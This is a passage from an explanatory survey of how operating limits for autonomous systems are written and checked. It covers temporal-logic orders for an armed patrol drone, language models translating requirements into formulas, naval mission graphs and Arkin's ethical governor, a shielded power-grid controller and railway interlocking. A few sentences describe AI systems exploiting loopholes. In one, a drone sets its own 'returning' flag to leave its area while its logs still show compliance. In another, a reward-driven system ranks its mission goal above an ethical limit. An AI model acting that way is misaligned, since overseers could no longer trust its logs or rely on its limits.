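The **lost-link order**, translated word for word, is

G (H≤60 (not link) → F≤10 returning).

A drone could satisfy this by heading home for one second in every ten and patrolling for the other nine. The formula also has an odd consequence if the link comes back after 65 seconds, because the drone must still turn for home by the 70th. A version with only a past operator solves both problems:

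G (H≤70 (not link) → (returning or landed)).

Once the link has been down for 70 seconds, the drone must be on its way home or on the ground. This obligation lasts until the link returns.

### Robustness

A drone 15 metres from the edge of the box and a drone 3 km from it both satisfy the box order, but an operator would want to know which is which. Robustness gives the answer as a signed number, which is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails, and whose size is the margin. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) defines STL both ways, with a true-or-false meaning and a numerical one. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

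- A predicate of the form *f* ≥ 0 has robustness *f*.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value over time, and F takes the largest.

Measured from the true edges, the robustness of the box predicate at one moment is the smallest of *x*, 10 − *x*, *y* and 6 − *y*, which is the distance to the nearest edge. Suppose this distance is 900, 400, 150 and 320 metres at four successive moments. Since the order uses G, its robustness over the four moments is the smallest of these, 150 metres. The drone's position could be wrong by up to 150 metres and the order would still hold. This margin covers a normal receiver error of 10 metres, but not the 4 km error that false satellite signals caused in the earlier example. If the third value were −40 metres, the drone would have been 40 metres outside the box, and the order's robustness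 would be −40 metres.

Because G keeps only the worst moment, a drone that once came within 150 metres of the edge gets the same score as one that stayed 150 metres from it all day. If the drone fires on an authorisation 118 seconds old, it has 2 seconds to spare, which cannot be compared directly with a margin of 150 metres. To compare them, an engineer can divide each margin by its measurement error. With a 10-metre position error and a clock accurate to 1 second, the margins become 15 and 2, so the authorisation is the tighter constraint. Test engineers also use robustness to steer simulations towards the flights most likely to break a rule.

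### Checking for conflicts and loopholes

Each formula may make sense alone, but the drone has to obey them all together. We place the base at *x* = 5, *y* = −3, which is 3 km south of the box, and start the trace when the drone is already on patrol.

One test is satisfiability, which checks whether any trace makes every formula true. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents an algorithm for this test in STL. The drone's orders pass because the drone can stay in the box if the link never fails. The problem arises only when the link fails, which the drone cannot control. A stricter test is realisability, which checks whether the drone can obey every order whatever its environment does. FRET can run a check of this kind, according to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026).

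The drone cannot obey all its orders if the link fails at time 0 and stays down. It must be returning by second 70, and a drone that keeps returning eventually reaches its base, where *y* is −3. But the box order requires *y* to be at least 0.01 at every moment. The tool can find this conflict only if the engineer has specified that returning leads to the base. If "returning" were just a flag in the software, the drone could set the flag, hover in the box and obey every formula.

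The obvious repair is an exception:

G (inside or returning).

The conflict is gone, but there is now a loophole. The drone's own software decides when "returning" is true, so the drone may leave the box in any direction whenever the software sets that flag. It could follow a lorry 20 km east and switch the flag off once it was back inside, and every log entry would comply. An AI planner that searches for the route with the most vehicle sightings could well find this one, even if nobody intended it.

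The exception should therefore depend on where the drone is as well as on what it declares. Let "corridor" be a strip 1 km wide that runs from the box to the base:

4.5 ≤ *x* ≤ 5.5 and −3.1 ≤ *y* ≤ 0.5.

The order becomes

G (inside or (corridor and returning)).

A false declaration now lets the drone enter only a narrow corridor on the way to its own base. The corridor has to overlap the box. If it stopped at *y* = 0, the 10-metre safety margin would leave a gap between the two, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second would log about three violations on every trip home. The flight out needs the same exception. The drone could also loiter in the corridor or fire from it, so the engineer might add a time limit for landing and the rule release → inside.

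A realisability check would not have found the loophole, since a drone can easily obey rules that are too weak. To look for loopholes, the engineer has to describe a flight that ought to be forbidden, such as leaving by the eastern edge, and check whether the formulas permit it. This method finds only the loopholes that someone thinks to look for.

### When other formalisms are worth the trouble

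Temporal logic works well for the drone's measurable orders but is awkward for expressing permission. "The drone may use the corridor" rules out no trace, so it is empty as a constraint. Deontic logic has separate operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. It can also express duties that arise after a violation, such as "do not leave the box, but if you do, come straight back". The temporal formula "G inside" becomes false once the drone leaves the box and doesn't specify what the drone should do next. However, engineers have far fewer mature tools for deontic logic, and its standard version gives paradoxical results for these follow-up duties. It is most useful for organising the upper layers of law and policy, with their permissions and waivers, before anyone writes formulas for the aircraft.

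Defeasible logic handles exceptions by letting a rule hold unless a stronger rule overrides it. Engineers can write "stay in the box", "returning drones may use the corridor" and "nobody may use the corridor during an air raid" as separate rules and rank them. In temporal logic, they would have to rewrite the formula for "stay in the box" for each new exception. Defeasible logic is therefore attractive for rules of engagement that change every week or differ between allies. However, adding one rule can overturn a conclusion that followed from the old ones, so engineers must repeat their checks after every change.

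A ranked rulebook helps when a system can neither obey every rule nor shut down, as happens on a power grid. The system measures how badly each possible plan violates each rule. It then chooses the plan that violates the highest-ranked rule least, and uses lower rules only to break ties. Suppose a grid controller must either run a line 4% above its limit or disconnect 2,000 homes. If the line limit ranks above keeping homes supplied, the controller disconnects the homes. Under a strict ranking, it would also disconnect 200,000 homes to prevent a 0.1% overload, so the rules need thresholds as well as ranks.

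An automaton is a diagram of states, with arrows for the events that lead from one state to another. Software can convert any LTL formula into an automaton, and Menghi and colleagues designed one for each of their LTL patterns. The states for the lost-link order could be "link up", "down for less than 70 seconds", "down for longer" and "violated". Automata are often easier to use than formulas for a procedure with fixed steps, such as starting an engine. They can become unwieldy for rules that apply all the time, because an automaton may grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

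Contracts divide a requirement among components by stating what each component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. For the drone to begin returning within 10 seconds, the radio might guarantee to report an outage within 1 second, the mission software to respond within 2, and the flight controller to start the turn within 6, assuming winds below 15 metres per second, for a total of 9 seconds. If the armed aircraft takes 12 seconds to turn, engineers can tell which contract has failed. Farrell and colleagues note that FRET can export its requirements as contracts for automatic checking. Writing contracts takes considerable work and is most worthwhile when several suppliers build the parts.

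### Translation by language models

Language models can now write many of these formulas from plain English. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tests two leading general-purpose models and the team's own small translator, which runs on board a robot. A translation counted as correct only if it was true of exactly the same traces as the reference formula. The table gives the percentage correct.

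| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Onboard translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions to a robot that visits places and handles objects | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.0 |
| 1,992 sentences with nested formulas, in shapes that the onboard translator had not seen in training | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| 599 commands to a mine rover | 97.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

The two large models ran only once each, in remote data centres that a drone under jamming could not reach. The onboard translator picks from fixed options, such as whether an instruction forbids a place and which place it means, so its output is always a well-formed formula. On the first and third test sets it needs about a second per instruction on a Raspberry Pi, a bank-card-sized computer. The high scores for the rover come from a favourable setting, in which the list of predicates was known and a language model had paraphrased the commands.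 Schön and colleagues acknowledge that instructions written by people are scarce.

Requirements from real documents are harder to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six somewhat older models translate 15 such requirements five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on 83% of its attempts. The most common error, found in 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. Another 29 errors were badly framed predicates, and in 23 cases the formula could be satisfied by behaviour that broke the requirement.

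One short rule defeated most of the models. It permits a manual override except during EMCON and HERO, which are naval terms for restricting radio emissions and for protecting munitions from them. Only two of the six models got it right even once. A typical attempt was

G ((automatic and not EMCON and not HERO) → X permitted).

During EMCON, the "if" half is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system permits an override. The formula never forbids an override because the arrow points the wrong way; it should run from "permitted" to "not EMCON and not HERO". The same mistake in the drone's authorisation order would produce "authorised → release", which obliges the drone to fire whenever it has permission and also allows it to fire without permission.

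Accuracy also falls when a model must use an existing system's predicates. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, wrote well-formed formulas 78.2% of the time after seeing five examples, but only 14.7% had the right meaning. It often misnamed or invented predicates. For STL, which the drone's deadlines require, *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) reports 62.4% accuracy, as judged by people, for a purpose-built system. Newer models would probably do better on both tests. Still, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study with an open-ended range of tasks in which fewer than 10% of formulas had the wrong meaning.

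The reference answers can be wrong too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports an audit that found about 42% of the formulas incorrect in each of two datasets. Those datasets use first-order logic, which has no time operators, but similar errors in temporal-logic datasets would mean that the published accuracy figures could be too high or too low.

Somebody therefore has to check the output, and reading formulas is a poor way to do it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether STL specifications would guarantee that a robot team won a game of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45%. Half the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve invalid specifications, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but rewriting the formulas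 as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

Newcomb and Ochoa suggest having the model explain its formula and drawing the formula as a timeline. The explanation could repeat the model's misreading, but the timeline comes from the formula itself. Mavridou and colleagues discuss using structured English as an intermediate step. If the model writes a sentence in FRETISH, FRET's structured English, and FRET translates it into a formula, a person can look for mistakes in the English.

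Another approach is to ask people about examples. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels traces as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, while a program eliminates the formulas that don't fit. The program identified the right formula in every benchmark case after a few queries. For the lost-link order, it could describe a drone that regains its link after 65 seconds and carries on patrolling. An officer who doesn't know temporal logic can say whether that is acceptable, and the answer determines which of the two lost-link formulas is right.

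## Naval robot missions encoded as machine-checkable orders

The drone's formulas limit a flight as a whole, but a commander usually gives orders as a series of tasks, with instructions for what to do if one goes wrong. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, who have worked on underwater robots since the early 1990s, have gradually turned such orders into a form that officers can read and software can check. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole method.

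### Three levels of command

The robot's software has three levels, modelled on the division of labour on a crewed warship. The execution level carries out single commands such as "left rudder 30 degrees", as junior sailors do. The tactical level, like the officers on watch, combines those commands to follow a course or search an area. The strategic level acts as the commanding officer and picks the next task according to how the last one ended.

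*Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) explains that the strategic level uses only logic, without numbers or continuous time, and applies it to reports from the tactical level. The tactical level keeps the robot's picture of its surroundings, so a breach shows up there first. The strategic level then determines how the robot responds.

The team puts constraints at the top partly for legal reasons. Navies already hold commanders responsible for forces they cannot contact, but commanders can be held responsible only for orders whose results they could foresee. The top level is also small enough to test completely. In one practice mission, an underwater robot searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets another robot and returns. If each task can only succeed or fail, the mission can unfold in 18 ways, and a person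 can work through all of them before launch.

Nobody can test a search routine on every possible seabed. But if the routine gets stuck, it times out and counts as a failure, which the mission orders already cover. The team therefore accepts AI methods at the tactical level but not at the top level.

### A graph with three exits

The orders take the form of a mission execution automaton, a diagram of states like the automata in the previous section. Each state is a goal, such as "search area A". An outside agent carries out the goal and reports the result. The agent can be a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, and the diagram works the same way for all three.

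Each goal has separate exits for success, failure and constraint. The constraint exit is for when continuing would break a limit. The failure exit is only for irrecoverable failures, so if an engine doesn't start at the first attempt, the goal is still in progress.

In the 2013 version, a breach counted as a failure, and the paper only proposed a separate exit. Later tests of the practice mission show why the separation is useful. If the search of area A fails, the robot searches area B, but if a constraint stops the search, the robot skips area B and goes to meet the other robot. Searching area B makes sense when the robot has found nothing in area A, but a robot that stopped because its navigation had drifted would take the same fault into area B.

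Every constraint must have a yes-or-no answer. One from the practice mission keeps the robot away from shipping:

distance from shipping lane ≥ 1,000 m or depth ≥ 20 m.

Other constraints can come from civil rules. The Naval Postgraduate School lists an identity beacon and clearance to enter an area for a given period. Sensors, a simulation or a human supervisor may determine whether a constraint is met. The patrol drone's ban on excessive harm could therefore enter the graph only as a question to a person. Under this method, the people who write the mission must also resolve conflicts between ethical priorities before launch.

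### Tracing a counter-piracy mission

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes four naval scenarios in which robots help recover a sailor overboard, track a lifeboat, defend a merchant ship from pirates, and respond to a deception involving a hospital ship. The report proposes qualifying robots for such missions in four grades, much as navies qualify sailors. The weapons maker Raytheon funded the project.

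Brutzman (2019) encodes the pirate scenario in a machine-readable file, *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*, as 49 numbered goals, and calls the constraint exit "exception". The robot launches from a warship, finds the merchant ship and follows it from beyond the range of small arms. If the situation changes, it enters a warning phase. It photographs the vessels nearby, classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and sends the results to the operational commander. At goal 32.3, it needs a human commander's approval before continuing. The table shows the main branches.

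| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9: Has the situation changed? | Begin the warning phase | Keep tracking the merchant ship | Go to the recovery point |
| 32.3: Commander confirms the classifications | Begin warnings | Return to tracking | Go to the recovery point |
| 35.1: Are the pirates retreating? | Return to tracking | Check for an attack | Go to the recovery point |
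| 35.2: Are the pirates attacking? | Counterattack | Keep watching | Go to the recovery point |
| 36.0: Have the orders changed? | Fire a warning shot | Keep watching | Return to tracking |

If the commander refuses, the robot stays with the merchant ship, where it can still observe and report. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) labels the approval step as a requirement for using lethal force. The graph is consistent with this, because if we delete that step (goal 32.3), no path leads from the launch to the warning shot or the counterattack.

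However, the approval does not expire. After a counterattack, the robot can go back to watching the pirates, see another attack and fire again without returning to goal 32.3. The file allots 100 minutes to each of several steps in between. The approval could therefore be hours old when the robot fires, and boats that nobody has classified may have arrived. The patrol drone's 120-second rule would prevent this.

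The file also does not define "success" for goal 32.3. The requirement for approval appears only in the goal's description, which is written for human readers. The software executes a communication task with the note "Contact operational commander". If a programmer counted this task as a success once the message was sent, the robot would ask for permission and continue without waiting for the answer. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves such conditions implicit and that developers need separate text and diagrams to specify them.

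The graph also has no arrow leading to goal 43.0, where people monitoring the counterattack can interrupt it, or to the low-fuel procedure. The file is plainly a draft that still contains to-do notes, and both faults would be easy to repair. An automatic check should find faults of this kind.

### From mission file to ontology

The file is written in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which stores orders as text with labelled fields and has 12 types of goal, including "Search", "Rendezvous" and "Attack". A standard program can check that a file has the right fields in the right places. The team has written translators from AVCL into several programming languages, so that different robots can run the same orders.

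To check what the orders mean, the team translates them into the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary with logical restrictions on how its terms fit together. Its main terms are "Mission", "Goal", "Constraint" and "Vehicle". One restriction requires every mission to start with exactly one goal, and another requires every other goal to follow from that one. The second restriction should expose goal 43.0.

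Two relations tie a mission to a particular robot. *canExecute*(*V*, *G*) means that vehicle *V* can complete goal *G*, and *canIdentify*(*V*, *C*) means that *V* can recognise an imminent breach of constraint *C*. A vehicle may perform a mission only if

*canExecute*(*V*, *G*) holds for every goal *G* in the mission, and *canIdentify*(*V*, *C*) holds for every constraint *C* on it.

Suppose a mission requires a robot to stay 1,000 metres from other vessels, and a planner assigns the mission to a robot that cannot detect vessels at that range. The robot lacks *canIdentify* for this constraint, so the assignment is invalid no matter how well the robot can search.

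According to Brutzman and colleagues, a program called a reasoner can use these rules to prove that the vehicle is capable of every goal and that no possible execution of the mission disregards a constraint. It can also verify that at least one execution might achieve the goals, which guards against orders so strict that nobody could complete the mission.

These proofs take *canIdentify* as given. Someone has to enter it for each vehicle, or enter a sensor that implies it. The ontology also doesn't contain the conditions that make a breach imminent. The proof therefore shows that the orders are consistent with the claims about the vehicle, but those claims may be wrong. The proofs can also miss ordinary data errors. The pirate file gives the operating area's longitude as 121.506, while a comment beside it gives a point at Monterey, at about 121.9 degrees west. Mapping software normally treats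 a positive longitude as east, which would put the mission in the Yellow Sea off China without changing its logic.

### Why the team left Prolog, and what replaced it

The team's first robot, Phoenix, used Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Phoenix received rules, facts and goals, and Prolog searched for a way to satisfy the goals. In effect, the robot carried out its mission by proving that the mission was possible. An undetected contradiction in the rules could make the robot's behaviour unpredictable, and the team could not test every case.

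Brutzman and colleagues later tried Prolog for checking missions too, but rejected it as potentially undecidable. They turned to the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which was developed to describe information on the web. The version they use restricts what people can state so that a reasoner can always reach an answer. The translators still convert finished missions into Prolog, among other languages.

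OWL brought a different problem because it uses open-world reasoning, which treats a fact that nobody has entered as unknown, not false. The team meant the rule that every mission has a starting goal as a requirement. If a planner forgets to enter that goal, an ordinary database check would report an error, but an OWL reasoner uses the rule to infer that the mission has an unnamed starting goal and accepts the mission.

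OWL also allows one thing to have two names. If a planner enters two starting goals by mistake, the reasoner may infer that they are the same goal, since a mission can have only one starting goal. Such inferences are sensible on the web, where information is always incomplete, but mission orders are supposed to be complete. In 2022 the team was exploring SHACL, a language for checking data against a template. SHACL can treat a missing entry as an error.

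### Recognising an imminent breach

The method assumes that the robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues state this assumption and credit some rival approaches with at least confronting the problem. If the robot mistakes a fishing boat for a pirate boat, it can follow every arrow correctly and still attack the wrong people. Testing before deployment should measure how often a recognition system makes such mistakes.

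The team defends its approach mainly by pointing to the environment it chose. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* claims that telling friends, foes and neutrals apart is much simpler on the ocean than on land. The 2013 paper makes a similar point about underwater operations, where few civilians are present. This argument is plausible for a submarine robot that maps the seabed, but weaker in the pirate scenario, where the robot must pick out attackers among small boats close to a merchant ship, and fishermen may carry weapons too.

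The hospital-ship scenario involves a recognition failure. Attackers secretly attach transmitters to a hospital ship in harbour so that it appears to emit a warship's signals. In one version, a swarm of defending robots reacts as soon as the signals pass a threshold and damages or sinks the ship. In the other, the robots move towards the signal but must classify its source and get a human's confirmation before attacking. The human refuses, and the robots search for the intruders.

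Human confirmation helps only if the person has better information than the robot, such as a harbour chart that shows where the hospital ship is moored. It also takes time, so a checkpoint that suits a robot following pirates for hours would be too slow for missile defence. Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, designed automated rules for shooting down missiles and concluded that people could only override the system.

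### What the team tested at sea

The sea trials tested earlier, simpler versions of the method. Phoenix, about 1.8 metres long, ran missions at sea in the mid-1990s with no failure branches or ethical constraints. In Monterey Bay in the 2000s, its successor Aries, about 2.4 metres long, ran AVCL missions with success and failure exits.

The constraint exit came later, and its published tests were run in simulation. In the simplest tests, a person plays the robot. The software presents a goal, the person types "succeed", "fail" or "constraint", and the software presents the next goal. The team also uses its own simulator, the AUV Workbench, which models the physics of the vehicle and the water, and has run the practice mission in a US Army and Marine Corps combat simulation.

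Brutzman and colleagues list "tested operational maturity" among the method's advantages. That is fair for task sequencing, but the published sea trials don't show a robot breaking off a task because it recognised an imminent breach. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, which also sets out the project's aims, says that validated orders can give commanders confidence that robots "will not do what they are forbidden to do". The evidence so far supports more confidence in the orders than in the robots' ability to recognise a breach.

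### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a different safeguard in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor" sits between a robot's decision-making software and its weapon and checks each proposed attack. It borrows the terms "obligation" and "prohibition" from deontic logic, and it allows an attack only if

obligated and not forbidden.

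The check runs in this order:

1. Lethal force must be authorised and militarily necessary, and a person must have accepted responsibility for it.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty.
3. The attack must not violate any prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement.
4. At least one order must require the attack.
5. The governor searches through the available weapons, aim points and release positions for a combination that is likely to succeed and keeps civilian harm acceptably low.

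If any step fails, the robot holds fire. The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the patrol drone's third order, which lets the drone fire on any fresh authorisation. The governor allows an attack only if it is permitted and an order requires it. An operator can override a refusal but must accept responsibility for doing so.

Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in a simulator. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American forces watched a gathering of Taliban fighters through a drone's camera and held fire because the men were in a cemetery. The simulated drone found a similar gathering, and the governor blocked the attack because a prohibition protected the cemetery. In another scenario, no prohibition applied, and the governor selected an attack that would do less damage to the surroundings. These runs showed that the algorithm applies its rules correctly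 to the facts it receives, but because the simulator supplied those facts, they could not show that a real drone would get them right.

Critics concentrated on this gap. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that no available sensors could reliably distinguish fighters from civilians, so the governor would be applying sound rules to bad evidence. Others objected to its numerical treatment of civilian harm, as part of the wider dispute over whether anyone can codify the law of war. In 2013, Brutzman and colleagues on the Monterey team objected that Arkin's programme depended on computer models of moral reasoning that did not yet exist, including a robotic version of guilt. This objection is weaker against the governor itself, which only checks rules. Guilt belongs to a separate part of Arkin's design, which restricts the robot's use of weapons after an attack has done more harm than expected.

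Arkin replied that robots don't have to be perfect, only better than human soldiers at obeying the law of war. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait longer before firing. He supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met this standard, but opposed a permanent ban. His standard is reasonable, but whether robots meet it depends on their error rates in real conditions, which his simulations did not measure.

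The Monterey graph lets an officer see before launch that every route to an attack includes a request for approval. The governor does not provide this overview, but it checks each attack against the latest evidence, whereas the robot in the pirate mission needs approval only once. A robot could use both, following the graph to select tasks and using the governor to check each shot.

Brutzman and colleagues are more sceptical of systems that learn from numerical rewards, because such a system may rank the reward for a mission goal above an ethical limit. In the 2026 checkpoint system described earlier, the language model that judges compliance serves a purpose much like the governor's. It can interpret vague phrases that Arkin's algorithm could not, but its refusals are harder to predict.

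## Operating limits for AI in power grids and railways

The naval robots' main weakness was recognising what was around them. Grid and railway operators have less trouble with this, because meters report the flow on each power line and circuits in the track detect trains. The operating limits are also mostly numbers or yes-or-no facts. On a grid, the difficulty is that some limits concern failures that haven't happened yet, and sometimes no available action satisfies every limit. Railways largely avoid the second problem because trains can stop.

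### Line loading and the N-1 rule

Line loading is the power flowing through a line divided by the line's limit. With *fᵢ* for the flow on line *i* and *Lᵢ* for its limit, as before, the loading is

ρᵢ = |*fᵢ*| / *Lᵢ*,

and the constraint |*fᵢ*| ≤ *Lᵢ* becomes ρᵢ ≤ 1. A line that stays above 1 overheats and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it.

Lightning or a fault can remove a power line without warning, so grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires every limit to hold even after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 60 MW each into a city. Each has a loading of 0.6, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW and its loading rises to 1.2. Operating the lines this way breaks the N-1 rule, even though both loadings are below 1 before the failure.

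To comply, the operator has to reduce the total to 100 MW before anything fails, perhaps by running a more expensive power station inside the city. With three such lines, the total could be 200 MW, because any two could carry it. These figures assume that parallel lines share the load equally. In a real network, power divides according to the electrical properties of every path, so engineers have to calculate the result of each failure.

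In symbols, let ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the loading that line *i* would have if element *k* failed. The rule is

ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ 1 for every element *k* and every remaining line *i*.

Software has to compute ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ from a model of the network, because the failure is hypothetical and no meter can measure its effect. A log of the patrol drone's positions is enough to check the box order, but a log of line flows is not enough to check whether a grid met the N-1 rule, even if the logged value stays at 0.6 all day.

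### A learned grid controller with a safety check

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tests a way to keep a learned controller within line limits. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using numerical rewards. The result is a policy, which takes the state of the grid and proposes an action. Malik adds a shield, a component that checks each proposed action before it takes effect:

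1. The policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line.
2. A simulator calculates the loading of every line one step later.
3. If every loading would be at most 1, the action goes ahead.
4. If any would exceed 1, the shield blocks the action and substitutes another.

Disconnecting a line can relieve an overloaded neighbouring line by diverting power away from it. In the "hierarchical" version, an upper level chooses from a short list of changes to the network's layout that Malik selected in advance as safe, and a lower level checks the choice and carries it out.

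All the tests ran in Grid2Op, a simulator for grid controllers. Malik trained the policies on a small grid called Case14 and tested them there, with and without a forced line outage. Malik then tested them on a larger grid without retraining. These large-grid tests used a stricter variant of the shield. Each run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The table gives averages per run.

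| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | Single-level policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Single-level policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Single-level policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield without the two-level policy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
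| Large grid | Two-level policy without shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage on the small grid, the shield tripled the single-level policy's survival time. Without outages, it had a modest effect, raising survival from 164 to 188 steps and lowering average peak loading from 0.92 to 0.89.

The two-level policy did far better after an outage, but the shield blocked only one of its actions in every four runs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the policy and its list of safe options. Malik did not report testing the two-level policy without the shield after an outage, so the results do not show how much the shield added.

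Malik concludes that single-level policies are insufficient for safety-critical grid control. The large-grid results don't support this, since every controller survived all 200 steps and the plain single-level policy had almost the same peak loading as the full system. The paper also seems unfinished. It lists 118 buses (connection points) for the large grid in one place and 59 lines in another, figures that are unlikely to belong to the same network, and it still contains a note about replacing the charts.

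### What a one-step check misses

The shield checks the line loadings that an action would produce, but not whether the action satisfies the N-1 rule. It would accept the two lines at 0.6, although the failure of one would overload the other. With 59 lines, the controller has 60 possible actions, which are to do nothing or to disconnect any one line. Checking the N-1 rule for all of them would mean testing each against every further line failure, which takes about 3,500 simulations per step. A controller could instead test only its top-ranked action, with about 60 simulations, and try others if that one does not pass.

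Looking only one step ahead causes a different problem. Suppose three parallel lines, again with limits of 100 MW each, carry 180 MW in total, and the controller disconnects one of them. The load on the other two rises to 90 MW each, so the action passes the check. Over the next hour, demand climbs to 210 MW, which puts 105 MW on each line. If a maintenance crew has started work on the third line, the controller cannot reconnect it in time to prevent an overload, even though every action passed its check. Simulating further ahead would help, but it relies on demand and weather forecasts, which become less reliable with every hour. Malik names longer predictions as future work.

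Sometimes every available action fails the shield's check. After the failure in the two-line example, 120 MW flows through a line with a limit of 100 MW. A controller that can only disconnect lines must either leave the loading at 1.2 or cut off the city. In Malik's main description, the shield picks the admissible action closest to the one the policy proposed, but that rule can't be applied here because no action is admissible. The paper's appendix describes a simpler version that does nothing whenever it blocks an action, which would leave the line overloaded. The average peak loading of 1.14 for the shielded single-level policy shows that overloads occurred with the shield running. Malik's claim that the shield keeps hard limits "independently of policy quality" is therefore too strong.

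A better specification would cover this case. Lines take time to heat up, so operators often allow a higher loading for a short period. With time in minutes, an engineer could write

G (ρ ≤ 1.25) and G not (H≤15 (ρ > 1)).

The loading may never exceed 1.25, and it may not stay above 1 for 15 consecutive minutes. The surviving line can now stay at 1.2 for up to 15 minutes, which gives the controller time to start 20 MW of generation in the city or disconnect 20 MW of demand. Both options must be added to its list of actions, which the appendix limits to doing nothing and disconnecting lines.

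The formula doesn't determine which customers lose power. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. The line limits don't forbid this, so the specification also needs a priority rule, such as the rule that hospitals are disconnected last.

### Interlocking

Railways have a much older kind of shield. An interlocking is the logic that stops two trains from being given conflicting routes. A route is a path from one signal to the next, and it may cross several sets of points, the movable rails that switch a train between tracks. Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, describe how a Belgian interlocking handles a request for a route:

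1. It checks that no other route has reserved the points or track sections involved.
2. It moves the points into position and locks them.
3. It checks that the points have actually moved.
4. It turns the signal at the start of the route green.

As the train passes, the interlocking releases each section behind it.

Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, defines conflict in predicate logic, which has the words "every" and "some". Two different routes conflict if they share some piece of track:

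conflict(*r*₁, *r*₂) means *r*₁ ≠ *r*₂ and, for some track unit *u*, *u* is part of *r*₁ and *u* is part of *r*₂.

The central rule of interlocking is then

G (conflict(*r*₁, *r*₂) → not (locked(*r*₁) and locked(*r*₂))), for every *r*₁ and *r*₂.

The same text works for any station because engineers only have to specify which track units belong to which route. Eriksson also gives a broader rule that a green signal must lead into a route that is locked and free of trains, with its points in the right position and no conflicting route locked.

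Busard and colleagues checked such rules on a model of Namêche, a small Belgian station with 14 routes, 7 sets of points and 7 track circuits. They translated the station's interlocking data into the model automatically, but wrote the rules by hand from the track layout so that a mistake in the data would not reappear in the rules. Checking 132 rules of the form "this never happens" took less than 15 minutes. The team then deliberately put errors into the data. One error, a missing lock, let two trains collide head-on in the model, and the tool found the collision and the events that led to it.

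The model's collision rule requires that the fronts of two trains never occupy the same position. This rule alone does not cover a train running into the back of another, so a separate rule keeps a signal red until every track circuit on the route is clear. The model assumes that trains obey signals, so the proof does not cover a driver who passes a red one. The model also leaves out speed and level crossings.

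To show what happens when a check is missing, Eriksson deletes one condition from a signal's logic in a model of a small railway, so that the signal no longer depends on whether a particular track is empty. The tool then finds a situation in which the signal is green while a train is standing on that track. Eriksson also points out that an interlocking that always kept the signal red would pass verification but be useless, like the patrol drone that circles with its camera off.

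These methods have been used on real railways. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021), written by the developers of the verification tool SafeCap, reports that they used it on 26 mainline interlockings in two years. At the time, the tool only supplemented the usual manual checks and tests, and the developers were preparing the safety argument for letting it replace some of them.

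### The B method on Paris Metro line 14

Interlocking rules determine which routes are available, but a driverless metro also needs software to control the trains. The Paris operator, RATP, had learned how hard it is to check such software after writing it. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that doubts arose about the safety software for the RER A suburban line before it entered service. Engineers had to build a formal model of the existing code, which ran to more than 60,000 lines.

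For line 14, which opened in October 1998 as the city's first driverless metro line, the supplier Matra started from the formal model. It used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification and turn it into a program in small steps, with a proof for each step. A simplified example, which is not line 14's actual code, shows how this works. Let auth(*t*) be the set of track sections that train *t* may enter. The specification requires that for any two trains *t* and *u*,

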